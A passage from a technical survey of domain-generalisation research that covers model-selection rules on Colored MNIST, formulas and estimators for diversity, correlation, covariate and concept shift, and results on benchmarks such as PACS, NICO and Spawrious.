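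The leave-one-out scores are lower still, and poor even on the easy tests. With two training domains, each trial model trains on only one and is scored on the other. If the held-out rate is 0.1, the training domains have rates of 0.2 and 0.9. The model trained at 0.2 learns to follow colour and gets about 10% of images right at 0.9. The model trained at 0.9 learns the opposite of colour and gets about 20% right at 0.2. A barely trained network that guesses gets 50% right, so the rule ranks it higher. This would explain why so many final scores are close to 50%.

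IRM cannot help here either, because it works by comparing domains and has only one to train on. When the held-out rate is 0.9, the colour rule carries over from each training domain to the other, so leave-one-out selects it just as ordinary validation does. Leave-one-out therefore needs at least three training domains before methods that compare domains can help, and those domains must differ from one another in the same way that the test domain differs from them.

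With oracle model selection, IRM beats ERM by 35 points on the reversed domain. MMD beats ERM by 20 points there, but its 50.2% accuracy is about the same as random guessing.

A baseline score for ERM means little without its selection rule. ERM scores 10.0% under training-domain selection and 30.0% under the oracle, although its objective is the same. The 10.0% matches the score of the colour rule. The 30.0% is close to the 33% that a network could reach by memorising every noisy training label, so the oracle may have picked settings that lead to more memorisation. ERM's score in the original IRM experiments, 17%, lies between the two.

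Averaging hides most of IRM's advantage. The 35-point gap shrinks to 12 points when averaged over three domains, and contributes less than 2 points to DomainBed's average over seven datasets. IRM's overall average was 69.2% under the oracle, and ERM's was 68.9%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that no method beats ERM's average by more than a point, but a method can still differ greatly from ERM on the one test with a reversed correlation.

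A reader who has only a published average can estimate the score on the reversed domain by tripling the average and subtracting 146, the sum of two easy scores of 73. *Fishr* (2021), which introduced a method for matching gradient variance across domains, gives later oracle averages of 57.8% for ERM, 67.7% for IRM and 67.0% for V-REx. The corresponding estimates for the reversed domain are about 27%, 57% and 55%.

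The choice of model-selection rule hardly matters on Rotated MNIST, where ERM averages 98.0%, 98.0% and 98.1% under the three rules. Features that help at the training angles also help at a new one, so validation on the training domains selects models that also do well at the new angle.

### Is it legitimate to tune on the test domain?

The first IRM and REx scores on Colored MNIST relied on settings tuned on the test domain. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* strikes through the affected scores in its table and calls access to the test domain methodologically inappropriate, because the goal is to find methods that work on unknown distributions.

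*Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) considers oracle selection necessary for correlation shift, because training and test accuracy traded off for every method it tried on Colored MNIST. For diversity shift, it selects on the training domains because the two accuracies rose together. The trade-off is real, but this policy requires knowing which kind of shift to expect, which is itself information about the test domain.

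Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz accept oracle results for methods that are still incomplete, provided that researchers label them as oracle results, limit access to the test domain, and do not compare them with baselines tuned without the oracle. They point out that without a limit on access, researchers could train on the test data.

An oracle score shows whether any setting in the search makes the network ignore colour, while a score without the oracle shows whether a user who had only the training domains would have found that setting. IRM's oracle score of 65.2% is good evidence that such a setting exists, but its score of 10.1% without the oracle shows that ordinary validation does not find it.

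The oracle selects for success in one particular domain, not for ignoring colour, so it would also choose a network that predicts the opposite of the label that colour suggests over one that reads shape perfectly.

One way to choose settings without the test domain is to tune on a different dataset. The REx experiments used settings tuned on VLCS, a collection of photographs, and applied them unchanged to another collection, PACS. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz caution that how well this works depends on how closely the two datasets are related.

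Another option is to apply the method's own objective to held-back images. With 0–1 loss and a penalty weight of 10,000, the V-REx objective is 0.5 for the shape rule, 1.0 for always predicting the same class, and 25.3 for the colour rule. Minimising it would therefore select the shape rule without any test data. But someone still has to choose the penalty weight, which sets how much instability to tolerate. The objective can't be used for this because lowering the weight never raises it, and a weight of zero turns it back into ERM.

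### Scoring the worst domain instead of one domain

A single test domain is also weak evidence for a claim about unknown domains. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem ?* (2020) draws ten colour-flip rates at random between 0 and 1 and reports the worst accuracy among them. On this measure, the colour rule scores about 9% on average, and so does the opposite rule, which would score 90% in the usual test domain.

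Random draws are unnecessary, however. A domain with flip rate $p$ is a mixture of one in which colour always matches the label and one in which it never does. For any fixed network $f$, the error rate is therefore

$$R_p(f)=(1-p)\,R_0(f)+p\,R_1(f)$$

The worst case over all flip rates is the larger of $R_0$ and $R_1$, so two test sets, with flip rates of 0 and 1, are enough to find it.

For more complex data, *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) computes a bound on the worst case from stated assumptions. The tester supplies a causal diagram, which shows which variables influence which, and lists the mechanisms that may differ in the new domain. For Colored MNIST, only the mechanism that assigns the colour may differ.

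The procedure then fits a generative model to each training domain, with a small neural network for each mechanism. Mechanisms the tester has declared unchanged share their parameters across domains. The procedure adjusts the rest in the new domain to make the given classifier's error as large as possible. With unlimited data, the result is a tight bound, meaning the largest error the classifier can have in any domain consistent with the data and the diagram.

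Testing on a single domain can understate a classifier's worst-case error. In one simulated example, a classifier that used an unstable feature had errors of 1% and 4% in the training domains and 49% in one chosen test domain, but its worst-case error was about 90%.

The table gives their worst-case errors on Colored MNIST.

| Classifier | Worst-case error |
|---|---|
| ERM | about 0.95 |
| Group DRO | 0.90 |
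| IRM | 0.65 |
| Random guessing | 0.50 |
| Network trained on greyscale images | 0.25 |

All three methods trained on coloured images do worse than guessing. IRM's 0.65 is surprising, because its error in the original experiments was 0.33 at a flip rate of 0.9, and applying the formula above to those results gives only about 0.34 at a flip rate of 1. The IRM network that Jalaldoust and colleagues trained therefore probably relied on colour much more than the original one, whose settings were chosen using the test domain. The bound applies to one trained network, not to IRM in general.

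Jalaldoust and colleagues also train against the bound. Their algorithm finds the worst domain for the current classifier, adds data from it to a growing collection, and retrains to minimise the highest error across the collection. On Colored MNIST, the first generated domain linked green to class 1 and the second linked red to it. A classifier trained on both could no longer use colour, and its worst-case error fell to about 0.25, the lowest possible. They caution that comparing this result with those of the other methods is unfair, because those methods were not given a diagram.

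The approach replaces an arbitrary test domain with assumptions that others can inspect, and it could be used to select a model without test data. But the bound relies on the diagram being correct. If a new hospital changes something that the tester declared fixed, the error there can exceed the bound, and data from the old hospitals may not reveal the problem.

### What to report

Even a good test score may not show what a network has learned. *Fishr* compares the usual accuracies with accuracy on greyscale test digits, for networks trained on coloured digits. All the methods used settings optimised for IRM. The last column of the table is the training accuracy minus the test accuracy, divided by the colour rule's 75-point drop. It estimates the net share of images on which the network follows colour. A negative value means the network tends to predict the opposite of what the colour rule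 predicts.

| Method | Training | Test | Greyscale test | Net reliance on colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.4% | 14.0% | 71.0% | 97% |
| IRM | 71.0% | 65.6% | 66.1% | 7% |
| V-REx | 71.7% | 67.2% | 68.6% | 6% |
| Fishr, all layers | 69.6% | 71.2% | 70.2% | −2% |
| Fishr, all but the last layer | 65.6% | 73.8% | 70.0% | −11% |

ERM classifies greyscale digits more accurately than any other method here, so an inability to learn shape does not explain its failure. The network with the highest test score seems to use colour backwards on about a tenth of the images, and it would lose that advantage in a domain where colour and label agreed. The version of Fishr that penalises all layers is a better result despite its lower test score. These estimates are slightly rough because memorised noise raises training accuracy. Using held-back images from the training domains would avoid that problem.

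A report on a dataset of this kind should therefore include:

- **Scores for each domain.** Give the accuracy on every held-out domain, next to the accuracy on held-back images from the training domains.
- **The selection rule.** State which data it used, how many settings it tried and whether it could choose a checkpoint, and use the same rule for the baselines.
- **Chance and ceiling.** For the usual Colored MNIST test these are 50% and 75%. Add the 10% that the best rule for the training data would score.
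- **Greyscale controls.** A network trained on greyscale images shows what the architecture can achieve without colour. Greyscale test images show how much shape a colour-trained network has learned.
- **Repeated runs.** Repeat the whole search with new settings, data splits and initial weights, as DomainBed does three times. Under leave-one-out selection, CORAL's accuracy with the 0.1 domain held out was 24.5% with a standard error of 10.6 points, so a single search could have put it almost anywhere in the ranking.

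## Measuring how much of each shift a dataset contains

The builder of a digit dataset chooses the flip rates and rotation angles, and so knows the size of each shift in advance. Datasets of photographs or hospital records have no such settings, so researchers have to estimate the shifts from the data. They have proposed several measures, which can give very different results for the same dataset.

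### Formulas for diversity and correlation shift

Ye and colleagues start from features that do not determine the label, such as colour. Let $p(z)$ and $q(z)$ be the probabilities of a feature value $z$ in the training and test domains. The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the values that occur in only one domain, and $\mathcal{T}$ contains those that occur in both. Then

$$D_{\text{div}}=\frac12\int_{\mathcal{S}}|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz$$

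$$D_{\text{cor}}=\frac12\int_{\mathcal{T}}\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y\big|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)\big|\,dz$$

Either $p$ or $q$ is zero on $\mathcal{S}$, so diversity shift is half the total probability that the two domains give to unshared values. It equals 1 if all the test digits are blue and none of the training digits are. Correlation shift measures how much the label probabilities for each shared value differ between the domains.

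The square-root weight keeps rare values from dominating. A colour found on 1% of training images and 25% of test images gets a weight of 0.05, whereas a plain average would give it 0.13. Ye and colleagues accept that other formulas would be reasonable.

On Colored MNIST the calculation is short. Red and green each make up half of both domains, so each colour has a weight of one half. With flip rates of 0.1 in training and 0.9 at test, a digit in the colour of class 1 has label 1 with probability 0.9 and then 0.1. The probability of label 0 changes by the same amount, so

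$$D_{\text{cor}}=\tfrac12\big[\tfrac12(0.8+0.8)+\tfrac12(0.8+0.8)\big]=0.8$$

In general, the result is the difference between the two flip rates.

The two shifts also compete. A geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary mean, so $D_{\text{cor}}$ is at most half the probability that the domains give to shared values, and therefore

$$D_{\text{div}}+D_{\text{cor}}\le 1$$

No dataset can score highly on both diversity shift and correlation shift. Suppose every test digit has a new angle and the link between colour and label is reversed at test time, and let $z$ be the pair of angle and colour. Every pair is new, so diversity shift is 1 and correlation shift is 0, but a model that relies on colour would still fail because of the reversal. When diversity shift is high, a low correlation shift is therefore weak evidence that a dataset has no spurious correlation.

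### Estimating the shifts from images

Nobody hands the tester a list of the relevant features, so Ye and colleagues let a network find them:

1. Train a network to tell the training domain from the test domain. It reduces each image to eight numbers and combines these with the image's label to guess the domain. Sampling the classes equally in each domain removes any label shift.
2. Compute the eight numbers for every image and rescale them.
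3. Estimate the density of these features in each domain by placing a small Gaussian bump on every example and adding the bumps up.
4. Draw 10,000 points from the pooled density. A point counts towards diversity shift if either domain's density there is below $10^{-12}$.
5. A point counts towards correlation shift if both densities are above $5\times10^{-4}$. Bayes' rule gives its label probabilities from separate densities for each class.

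The network needs the label to tell the domains apart, because red and green are equally common in both. Colour and label disagree on 10% of training images and 90% of test images, so a network that uses both can identify the domain 90% of the time.

The table compares the estimates with hand calculations for a single training domain with a flip rate of 0.1. The third column shows the result of applying the formula to shape and colour jointly, assuming the usual 25% label noise.

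| Test flip rate | Formula, colour only | Formula, shape and colour | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

The estimates are in the right order but lower than the colour-only values. They closely match the joint calculation, which suggests that the eight numbers contain information about shape as well as colour.

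To test the measure of diversity shift, Ye and colleagues added a blue tint to the test digits, reduced the red or green by the same amount, and kept the flip rate at 0.1. The estimated diversity shift was 0.93 and the estimated correlation shift was 0.00. When they reversed the link between colour and label and gradually increased the difference in tint, the estimated correlation shift fell, as it must because the sum of the two shifts is limited.

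Measures that give a single number do worse. MMD, used here to measure the distance between two sets of images, stayed between 0.00 and 0.01 however strongly the colour link changed, but rose to 1.00 for the tint. The earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, rose only from 0.06 to 0.08 when the link reversed. Ye and colleagues also call it insensitive to diversity shift, which seems harsh, since it reached 0.29 for the tint. An older index, NI, rose for both changes, from 0.39 with no shift to 1.40 for the reversed link and 10.76 for the tint, but its value alone cannot show which kind of shift produced it.

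### What the estimator can miss

Ye and colleagues assume that both domains share one rule for labelling inputs. The noisy labels of Colored MNIST break this assumption. The formula for colour still works, but one of their theorems fails. The theorem limits the accuracy of a network that tells the domains apart to what the images alone allow, which is 70% for flip rates of 0.1 and 0.9, but checking whether the colour agrees with the noisy label gives 90%.

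Exact labels cause a different problem. Suppose shape determines the label and the features contain both shape and colour. The label probabilities for each combination are then the same in both domains, so the correlation shift is zero, even if the link between colour and label reverses completely. Measured on colour alone, the shift would be 0.8. Including shape therefore hides the change in what colour predicts. Ye and colleagues argue that including shape is harmless because its relationship with the label is stable, but their argument holds only for shape by itself.

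This may matter a lot for photographs, whose labels are usually close to exact. Two of the photographic datasets that Ye and colleagues assembled record the spurious attribute, so readers can calculate the correlation shift from the published group sizes. One is a version of CelebA, where gender is again the spurious attribute. The other is a subset of NICO, which shows animals and vehicles on snow, in forests, on beaches and on grass. Animals appear in 3.7% of the training pictures with snow and 90% of the test pictures with snow, and their share changes by the same amount in the other three contexts.

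| Dataset and attribute | From the group sizes or flip rates | First estimate | Estimate with calibrated thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, colour | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| CelebA, gender | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| NICO, context | 0.86 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

By the formula, NICO has the largest correlation shift of the three datasets, but it ranks last in the first estimates and level with CelebA in the calibrated ones. Its estimates may be low because the network failed to learn the contexts from so few pictures, or because its features still encoded the animals and vehicles. So a low estimate on photographs does not rule out a strong spurious correlation.

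The calibrated figures come from the code that Ye and colleagues released, which adjusts the density thresholds until two samples from the same distribution give shifts near zero. The choice of threshold can change a dataset's classification. The first estimates for Office-Home, a collection of everyday objects in four visual styles, were 0.17 for diversity shift and zero for correlation shift. With calibrated thresholds, both are 0.07.

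The measured shift also depends on the network's width. On Colored MNIST, the narrowest network gave an average correlation shift of 0.79 and the widest fully connected one gave 0.66, close to the colour-only and joint values, respectively, for rates of 0.1 and 0.9. Shape contains no further information about the domain once the label is known, so a narrow network can discard it without losing any such information, while a wide one has enough capacity to keep it.

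For these two networks, a t-test on the correlation estimates alone gives a p-value far below 0.001. Ye and colleagues report no significant difference between architectures, but their p-value for this pair, 0.70, is what a t-test gives if it pools the correlation estimates with the diversity estimates, which are all almost zero.

Training length had a larger effect with another architecture, EfficientNet. After the shortest training, five runs gave correlation shifts from 0.16 to 0.77, a spread too wide to rely on a single run. After the longest, they gave 0.82 to 0.98, more than the colour formula allows for any pair of the standard domains. Some diversity estimates exceed 1, although the true quantity cannot. One run on PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, gave 2.68.

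Finally, the formulas do not measure changes in how common a value is if it appears in both domains. Suppose colour is unrelated to the label, and 99.9% of training digits are red and the rest blue, while the test digits have the reverse proportions. Both shifts are then exactly zero, even though a network trained on ten thousand of these digits would have seen only about ten blue ones.

### Covariate and concept shift in NICO++

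Zhang, He and colleagues, in *NICO++*, measure covariate and concept shift directly. Their covariate measure takes two classifiers, records how often they disagree in each domain, and looks for the pair whose disagreement changes most:

$$M_{\text{cov}}=\sup_{h_1,h_2\in\mathcal{H}}\big|L_{\text{tr}}(h_1,h_2)-L_{\text{te}}(h_1,h_2)\big|$$

Here $L_{\text{tr}}$ and $L_{\text{te}}$ are the average losses on training and test inputs when one function's output is scored against the other's. If $\mathcal{H}$ contains every possible function and the loss is 0–1, the measure equals half the integral of $|p(x)-q(x)|$ over all inputs. Unlike diversity shift, it therefore includes changes in how often inputs occur, and it equals 0.998 for the red and blue digits above.

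For concept shift, let $f_{\text{tr}}$ and $f_{\text{te}}$ be the labelling rules of the two domains. Zhang and colleagues measure how often the rules disagree on training inputs and on test inputs, and report both the smaller and the larger figure:

$$M^{\min}_{\text{cpt}},\;M^{\max}_{\text{cpt}}=\min,\max\big\{L_{\text{tr}}(f_{\text{tr}},f_{\text{te}}),\;L_{\text{te}}(f_{\text{tr}},f_{\text{te}})\big\}$$

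The next table shows the results of applying both sets of formulas by hand to three datasets of digits. The calculations treat each image as a combination of shape class and colour, and use flip rates of 0.1 and 0.9 for the reversals.

| Change between domains | Diversity (colour) | Correlation (colour) | $M_{\text{cov}}$ | $M_{\text{cpt}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour link reverses, exact labels | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
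| Colour link reverses, 25% label noise | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 |
| All test digits turn blue | 1 | 0 | 1 | undefined |

Correlation shift does not distinguish the first two datasets, but the other two measures do. Judging whether more training data would help requires the measures from *NICO++*, and judging whether a colour shortcut would fail requires correlation shift.

Zhang and colleagues prove two bounds for any model $h$, provided that the loss is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, and that $\mathcal{H}$ contains both labelling rules:

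$$R_{\text{te}}(h)\le R_{\text{tr}}(h)+M_{\text{cov}}+M^{\min}_{\text{cpt}}$$

$$R_{\text{te}}(h)\ge M^{\max}_{\text{cpt}}-M_{\text{cov}}-R_{\text{tr}}(h)$$

They use the lower bound to derive the same standard for benchmarks as *Ego4OOD*, which is that covariate shift should be large and concept shift small, since otherwise no model that fits the training data can succeed. The colour reversal with exact labels meets this standard, but Colored MNIST does not, even though a model that uses only shape scores 75% in every domain of Colored MNIST. The bound only rules out success for models that match the training labels closely, and Colored MNIST is meant to reward models that do not.

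Estimating concept shift is harder because the labelling rules are unknown. Zhang and colleagues replace each domain's rule with a model trained on that domain. One of the two quantities then becomes the share of test images on which the model trained on the training domain disagrees with the model trained on the test domain. If the test-domain model is accurate, this share is roughly the training-domain model's test error. A high "concept shift" may therefore just measure the failure it is supposed to explain.

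The published values suggest that this happens. MNIST-M blends handwritten digits with patches of photographs, and the digit determines the label whatever the background, so its concept shift should be close to zero. The estimates are 0.24 and 0.45. The next table compares the two studies' estimates for three datasets, including DomainNet, a large collection of images in six styles.

| Dataset | Diversity | Correlation | Covariate | Concept, smaller to larger |
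|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.43 to 0.54 |
| DomainNet | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.25 to 0.61 |
| Office-Home | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.35 to 0.51 |

A sketch and a photograph of a giraffe have the same label, so a concept shift of about one half on PACS reflects the behaviour of models trained on one style more than any difference in the labels. The covariate shift estimates are also suspiciously low. Photographs and sketches hardly overlap as inputs, so the value for PACS would be close to 1 with an unrestricted class of functions and a 0–1 loss. The estimate of 0.33 must depend heavily on which models the search could find.

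*NICO++*, a collection of objects in varied natural contexts, has the highest covariate estimate in the comparison (0.34) and by far the lowest concept estimates (0.15 and 0.19). The low concept estimates could mean that its labels are more consistent, or that its domains are easier to generalise across, which would also make models agree more.

### Matching each input with a nearby one

The training data contain no blue digits, so concept shift is undefined for them. In *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, Chen and Xia therefore pair test inputs with nearby training inputs.

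They do so with optimal transport, which looks for the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another. A transport plan $\gamma$ pairs training inputs $x_S$ with test inputs $x_T$ so that every input in each domain receives its proper share. The covariate shift is the cost of the best plan $\gamma^*$:

$$S_{\text{cov}}=\min_\gamma\Big\{\mathbb{E}_\gamma\big[d(x_S,x_T)\big]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\gamma\,\|\,P_S\otimes P_T\big)\Big\}$$

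Here $d$ is a distance between inputs, and the KL term measures how far the plan is from pairing inputs at random. With any $\beta$ above zero there is only one best plan. The concept shift is the average distance between the label distributions of the paired inputs:

$$S_{\text{cpt}}=\mathbb{E}_{\gamma^*}\Big[W_1\big(P_S(Y\mid x_S),\,P_T(Y\mid x_T)\big)\Big]$$

where $W_1$ is the transport cost between the two label distributions, without a KL term. If both domains have the same inputs, the labels are deterministic and $\beta$ is zero, each input pairs with itself and the formula gives the usual concept shift.

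This definition always gives an answer, but it changes what "concept shift" means. If $y=x^2$ again, with training inputs uniform on $[0,1]$ and test inputs uniform on $[1,2]$, the covariate shift is 1, the average distance between the intervals. The concept shift is $\tfrac73-\tfrac13=2$, the difference between the average labels, even though every label comes from the same curve.

Ben-David and colleagues' example of alternating points, labelled 0 if odd and 1 if even, shows the advantage of the new definition. Each test point is paired with a neighbour that has the opposite label, so the concept shift is 1 and the covariate shift is tiny. The old definition treated this as a pure covariate shift, and the measure would not have indicated the failure.

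The two quantities limit the test error of any model $h$:

$$R_T(h)\le R_S(h)+L_h\,L'_\ell\,S_{\text{cov}}+L_\ell\,S_{\text{cpt}}$$

The constant $L_h$ limits how fast the model's output can change with the input. $L'_\ell$ limits how fast the loss can change with the output, and $L_\ell$ limits how fast it can change with the label. Both loss constants are 1 for absolute loss. For the straight line that ERM fits to the curve on $[0,1]$, the bound on the test error is about 3.06 and the true error is 1.00.

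### Estimates from samples and their bias

Chen and Xia's algorithm, DataShifts, estimates both shifts and the bound. A naive estimate of the covariate shift is far too high when the data has many dimensions, because two samples from the same distribution can lie far apart. With $N$ examples in $d$ dimensions, this bias shrinks like $N^{-1/d}$, so halving it in 128 dimensions would take $2^{128}$ times as many examples. DataShifts splits each domain's sample into halves and subtracts the squared distances between halves of the same domain from those between halves of different domains. In tests on Gaussian data whose true distance was known, this correction removed most of the error.

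The estimate of concept shift is also biased, because it compares single labels rather than label distributions and so counts label noise as shift. In one simulation with a true concept shift of 1, label noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 added 0.14 to the estimate, and noise with a standard deviation of 2 added 1.45.

On Colored MNIST, label noise can inflate the estimate of concept shift. Suppose that a network represents only shape, and that the two labels are two units apart, as the size of the published estimates suggests. The true concept shift is zero, because shape predicts the label equally well in every domain. But two images with the same shape have different noisy labels 37.5% of the time, so the estimate would be 0.75. For a network that represents only colour, the estimate would be 1.56 with the reversed domain as the test domain.

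### DataShifts on Colored MNIST and PACS

An ordinary distance can be used for raw inputs. Chen and Xia predicted the melting behaviour of enzymes from 20 measured features, treating each of 120 enzyme families as a test domain. The bound was just above the measured errors, and concept shift made up most of the bound.

For images, they use the features just before a network's last layer and treat only that last layer as the model $h$. The measured shifts therefore depend on the network as well as the dataset, and change during training. With ERM on Colored MNIST and the reversed domain held out, the concept shift was between 1.45 and 1.49 for every $\beta$ from 0.001 to 0.2. This is close to the 1.56 for colour alone, as expected of a network that relies on colour.

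In their main comparison, they trained networks with ERM, CORAL and MMD, choosing settings by validation on the training domains. They measured the bound and the test error repeatedly during training. On Colored MNIST, the bound followed the error well. Both were lower for CORAL and MMD than for ERM, which they take as evidence that reducing covariate shift helps.

They do not say which domain was held out in this comparison, and the conclusion depends on it. In DomainBed, under the same selection rule, MMD had no clear advantage over ERM on any of the three domains, including the reversed one. Ye and colleagues chose settings using the reversed domain and still got only 30.0% there with CORAL, against 29.9% for ERM. MMD reached 50.7%, about the same as guessing.

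Chen and Xia use absolute loss instead of accuracy, so a lower error can also come from lower confidence. On the reversed domain, a network that always assigns a probability of 1 to the class indicated by colour has an average absolute error of 0.90. If it assigns 0.85 instead, its error falls to 0.78, but its accuracy is still 10%. A network that always assigns 0.5 to each class has an error of 0.50, and if all its features have collapsed to a single point, its covariate shift is zero. CORAL and MMD push features together, so they could lower both the bound and the error in this way without making the network use shape. Accuracy on greyscale digits would help show whether the network uses shape.

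On PACS the bound was much looser, though it still rose and fell with the test error within each run. The bound may therefore help explain changes during one training run, but its absolute size is a poor measure of how hard a photographic dataset is.

### What a tester needs for each measure

| Measure | Needed from the test domain | What the tester has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation shift from recorded attributes | Labels and attributes, or a table of group sizes | The attribute |
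| Diversity and correlation shift from a network | Labelled examples | Network, training length and density thresholds |
| Covariate shift in *NICO++* | Inputs only | Class of models |
| Concept shift in *NICO++* | Enough labelled examples to train a model | Type of model |
| Covariate shift in DataShifts | Inputs only | A distance, or a network to supply the features |
| Concept shift in DataShifts | Labelled examples | The same, and a distance between labels |

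Anyone with labelled test data can compute the test error directly, so these measures are most useful for explaining an error or describing a benchmark before anyone trains on it. If the dataset records the suspected attribute, counting examples takes less compute and is more reliable than training a network.

Researchers who have no test data can apply any of the measures to pairs of training domains, but the results can be badly misleading. In Colored MNIST, the correlation shift between the two training domains is only 0.1, while the shift from either of them to the test domain is at least 0.7.

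## Photographic benchmarks, and whether any method handles both shifts

Photographic benchmarks divide in much the same way as the digit datasets. PACS and Office-Home change the style of the pictures, as Rotated MNIST changes the angle of the digits. Waterbirds, CelebA, NICO and Spawrious change which backgrounds or attributes accompany each label, as Colored MNIST does with colour. Their labels usually contain little noise, so most of them resemble the noise-free version of Colored MNIST more than the original.

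### New styles

PACS has seven classes, such as dogs, guitars and houses, in four styles (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches). Researchers train a model on three styles and measure its accuracy on the fourth, then repeat this for each style and average the four results. Office-Home works the same way, with 65 classes of everyday objects shown in artworks, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs. Random guessing would score 14% on PACS and 1.5% on Office-Home.

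Using ERM with a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, Ye and colleagues got 81.5% accuracy on PACS and 63.3% on Office-Home. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports 85.5% and 66.5% for the larger ResNet-50. The same network scored 96.3% and 80.4% on styles it had trained on, so its accuracy drops by 11 to 14 points on a new style. Reversing the colours in Colored MNIST lowers accuracy by over 70 points.

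*Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) points out that in standard domain generalisation datasets, the features specific to a domain do not correlate with the classes. Knowing that a picture is a sketch hardly helps predict whether it shows a dog or a guitar, so a network cannot do well in training by recognising the style alone. It can still fail on sketches if, for example, it has learned to recognise dogs by their fur texture.

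### Backgrounds and attributes linked to the label

In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of waterbirds are pasted onto water backgrounds and 95% of landbirds onto land. The usual score is accuracy on the worst of the four groups formed by bird type and background. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) reports that ERM has an average accuracy of 91.6% but only 70.8% on the worst group. All four groups occur in training, so Waterbirds tests a change in their proportions and includes no new domain.

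CelebA scores are hard to compare because researchers have made several tests from the same celebrity photographs. In the last-layer retraining experiments, ERM's worst-group accuracy at recognising blond hair was 46.9%. Ye and colleagues measure average accuracy in a separate test domain, where ERM scores 87.2%. Li and colleagues built CelebA-HB, in which the label is whether a person has a beard and the spurious attribute is whether they wear a hat. Its three domains are modelled on those of Colored MNIST, and ERM scores 16.8% on the hardest.

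In NICO, the link between object and context reverses at test time. ERM scores 72.1% on it, compared with 50% for guessing. Ye and colleagues did not use pretraining, because ImageNet contains many of the same animals and vehicles. Yadav and colleagues use a subset of NICO++, the successor to NICO, and measure accuracy on the worst combination of object and context. ERM scores 74.9% on that combination and 90.9% on average.

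### Generated dogs

Birds pasted onto backgrounds look artificial, and photographs found online seldom come in the proportions an experimenter wants. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) uses generated images instead. The images, made with a text-to-image model, show four breeds of dog on six backgrounds, with varied fur, pose and time of day. The researchers used an image-captioning model to help remove pictures with no visible dog. The dataset has about 152,000 images in six versions, each with two training domains and one test domain. Models are scored on their accuracy in the test domain, where guessing would give 25%.

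In the one-to-one versions, each breed has its own background in 97% of its images in one training domain and 87% in the other. The remaining images of all four breeds share a single background. For example, in the easy version, bulldogs appear mostly in the desert and labradors mostly on dirt during training, and the two breeds swap backgrounds at test time.

In the many-to-many versions, each pair of breeds appears with its own pair of backgrounds during training. For example, bulldogs and dachshunds might appear only on dirt or in the jungle, and labradors and corgis only in snow or on a beach. At test time, the two pairs of breeds swap backgrounds.

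The table gives accuracies with a pretrained ResNet-50.

| Version | ERM | IRM | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, easy | 77.5% | 75.5% | 89.7% |
| One-to-one, medium | 76.6% | 76.4% | 81.1% |
| One-to-one, hard | 71.3% | 74.9% | 79.7% |
| Many-to-many, easy | 83.8% | 76.2% | 81.3% |
| Many-to-many, medium | 53.1% | 67.8% | 65.2% |
| Many-to-many, hard | 58.7% | 60.9% | 68.0% |
| Average | 70.2% | 71.9% | 77.5% |

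Every method scored 98–99% on new images from the training distribution. When ERM misclassified a dog, it often predicted the breed that had appeared against that background in training.

The relation between background and label is exactly the same in both training domains, despite the change from 97% to 87%. In both domains, only bulldogs appear in the desert, so a desert background always means "bulldog", and each breed has a probability of one quarter given the shared background. IRM's constraint therefore does not rule out using the background, although Lynch and colleagues expected methods such as IRM to identify it as unreliable from this change.

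V-REx would penalise a rule based on the background alone, because the rule's risk differs between the domains. But a network could use the background when the background identifies the breed, and use the dog's appearance otherwise. This rule makes no errors in either training domain.

The many-to-many versions have the same problem, because a dirt or jungle background always means a bulldog or dachshund in the training images. A method can succeed on Spawrious only if something other than comparing domains, such as its pretraining or a general tendency to discard backgrounds, makes it rely on the dog instead of the background. CORAL's lead is evidence that it does better on such data, but not that it detected an unstable correlation.

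The ranking also depends on the network. A method that combines MMD alignment with an autoencoder had the best average with a ResNet-18, at 71.9%, but with a ResNet-50 it tied with ERM at 70.2%. The difficulty labels come from ERM's performance in early experiments, which puts ERM at some disadvantage on the hard versions.

### Sixteen methods on seven datasets

Ye and colleagues ran ERM and 15 other methods on both kinds of dataset. Their diversity-shift group consists of PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita (animals photographed by wildlife cameras in different places) and Camelyon17 (tissue images from different hospitals). Their correlation-shift group consists of Colored MNIST, CelebA and NICO.

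As in DomainBed, each method got three searches of 20 random hyperparameter settings. Model selection used validation data from the training domains for the first three diversity datasets, a separate shifted validation set for Camelyon17 and NICO, and the test domain for Colored MNIST and CelebA.

A method's ranking score goes up by one for each dataset on which its mean accuracy exceeds ERM's by more than one of ERM's standard errors, and down by one for each on which it is lower by more than that. Accuracies in the table are percentages. "Div." and "Cor." are the total scores for the two groups.

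| Method | PACS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | Camelyon17 | Div. | Colored MNIST | CelebA | NICO | Cor. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSC | 82.8 | 62.9 | 43.6 | 94.9 | +2 | 28.6 | 85.9 | 74.3 | −1 |
| MMD | 81.7 | 63.8 | 38.3 | 94.9 | +2 | 50.7 | 86.0 | 68.9 | −1 |
| SagNet | 81.6 | 62.7 | 42.3 | 95.0 | +1 | 30.5 | 85.8 | 69.8 | −2 |
| ERM | 81.5 | 63.3 | 42.6 | 94.7 | 0 | 29.9 | 87.2 | 72.1 | 0 |
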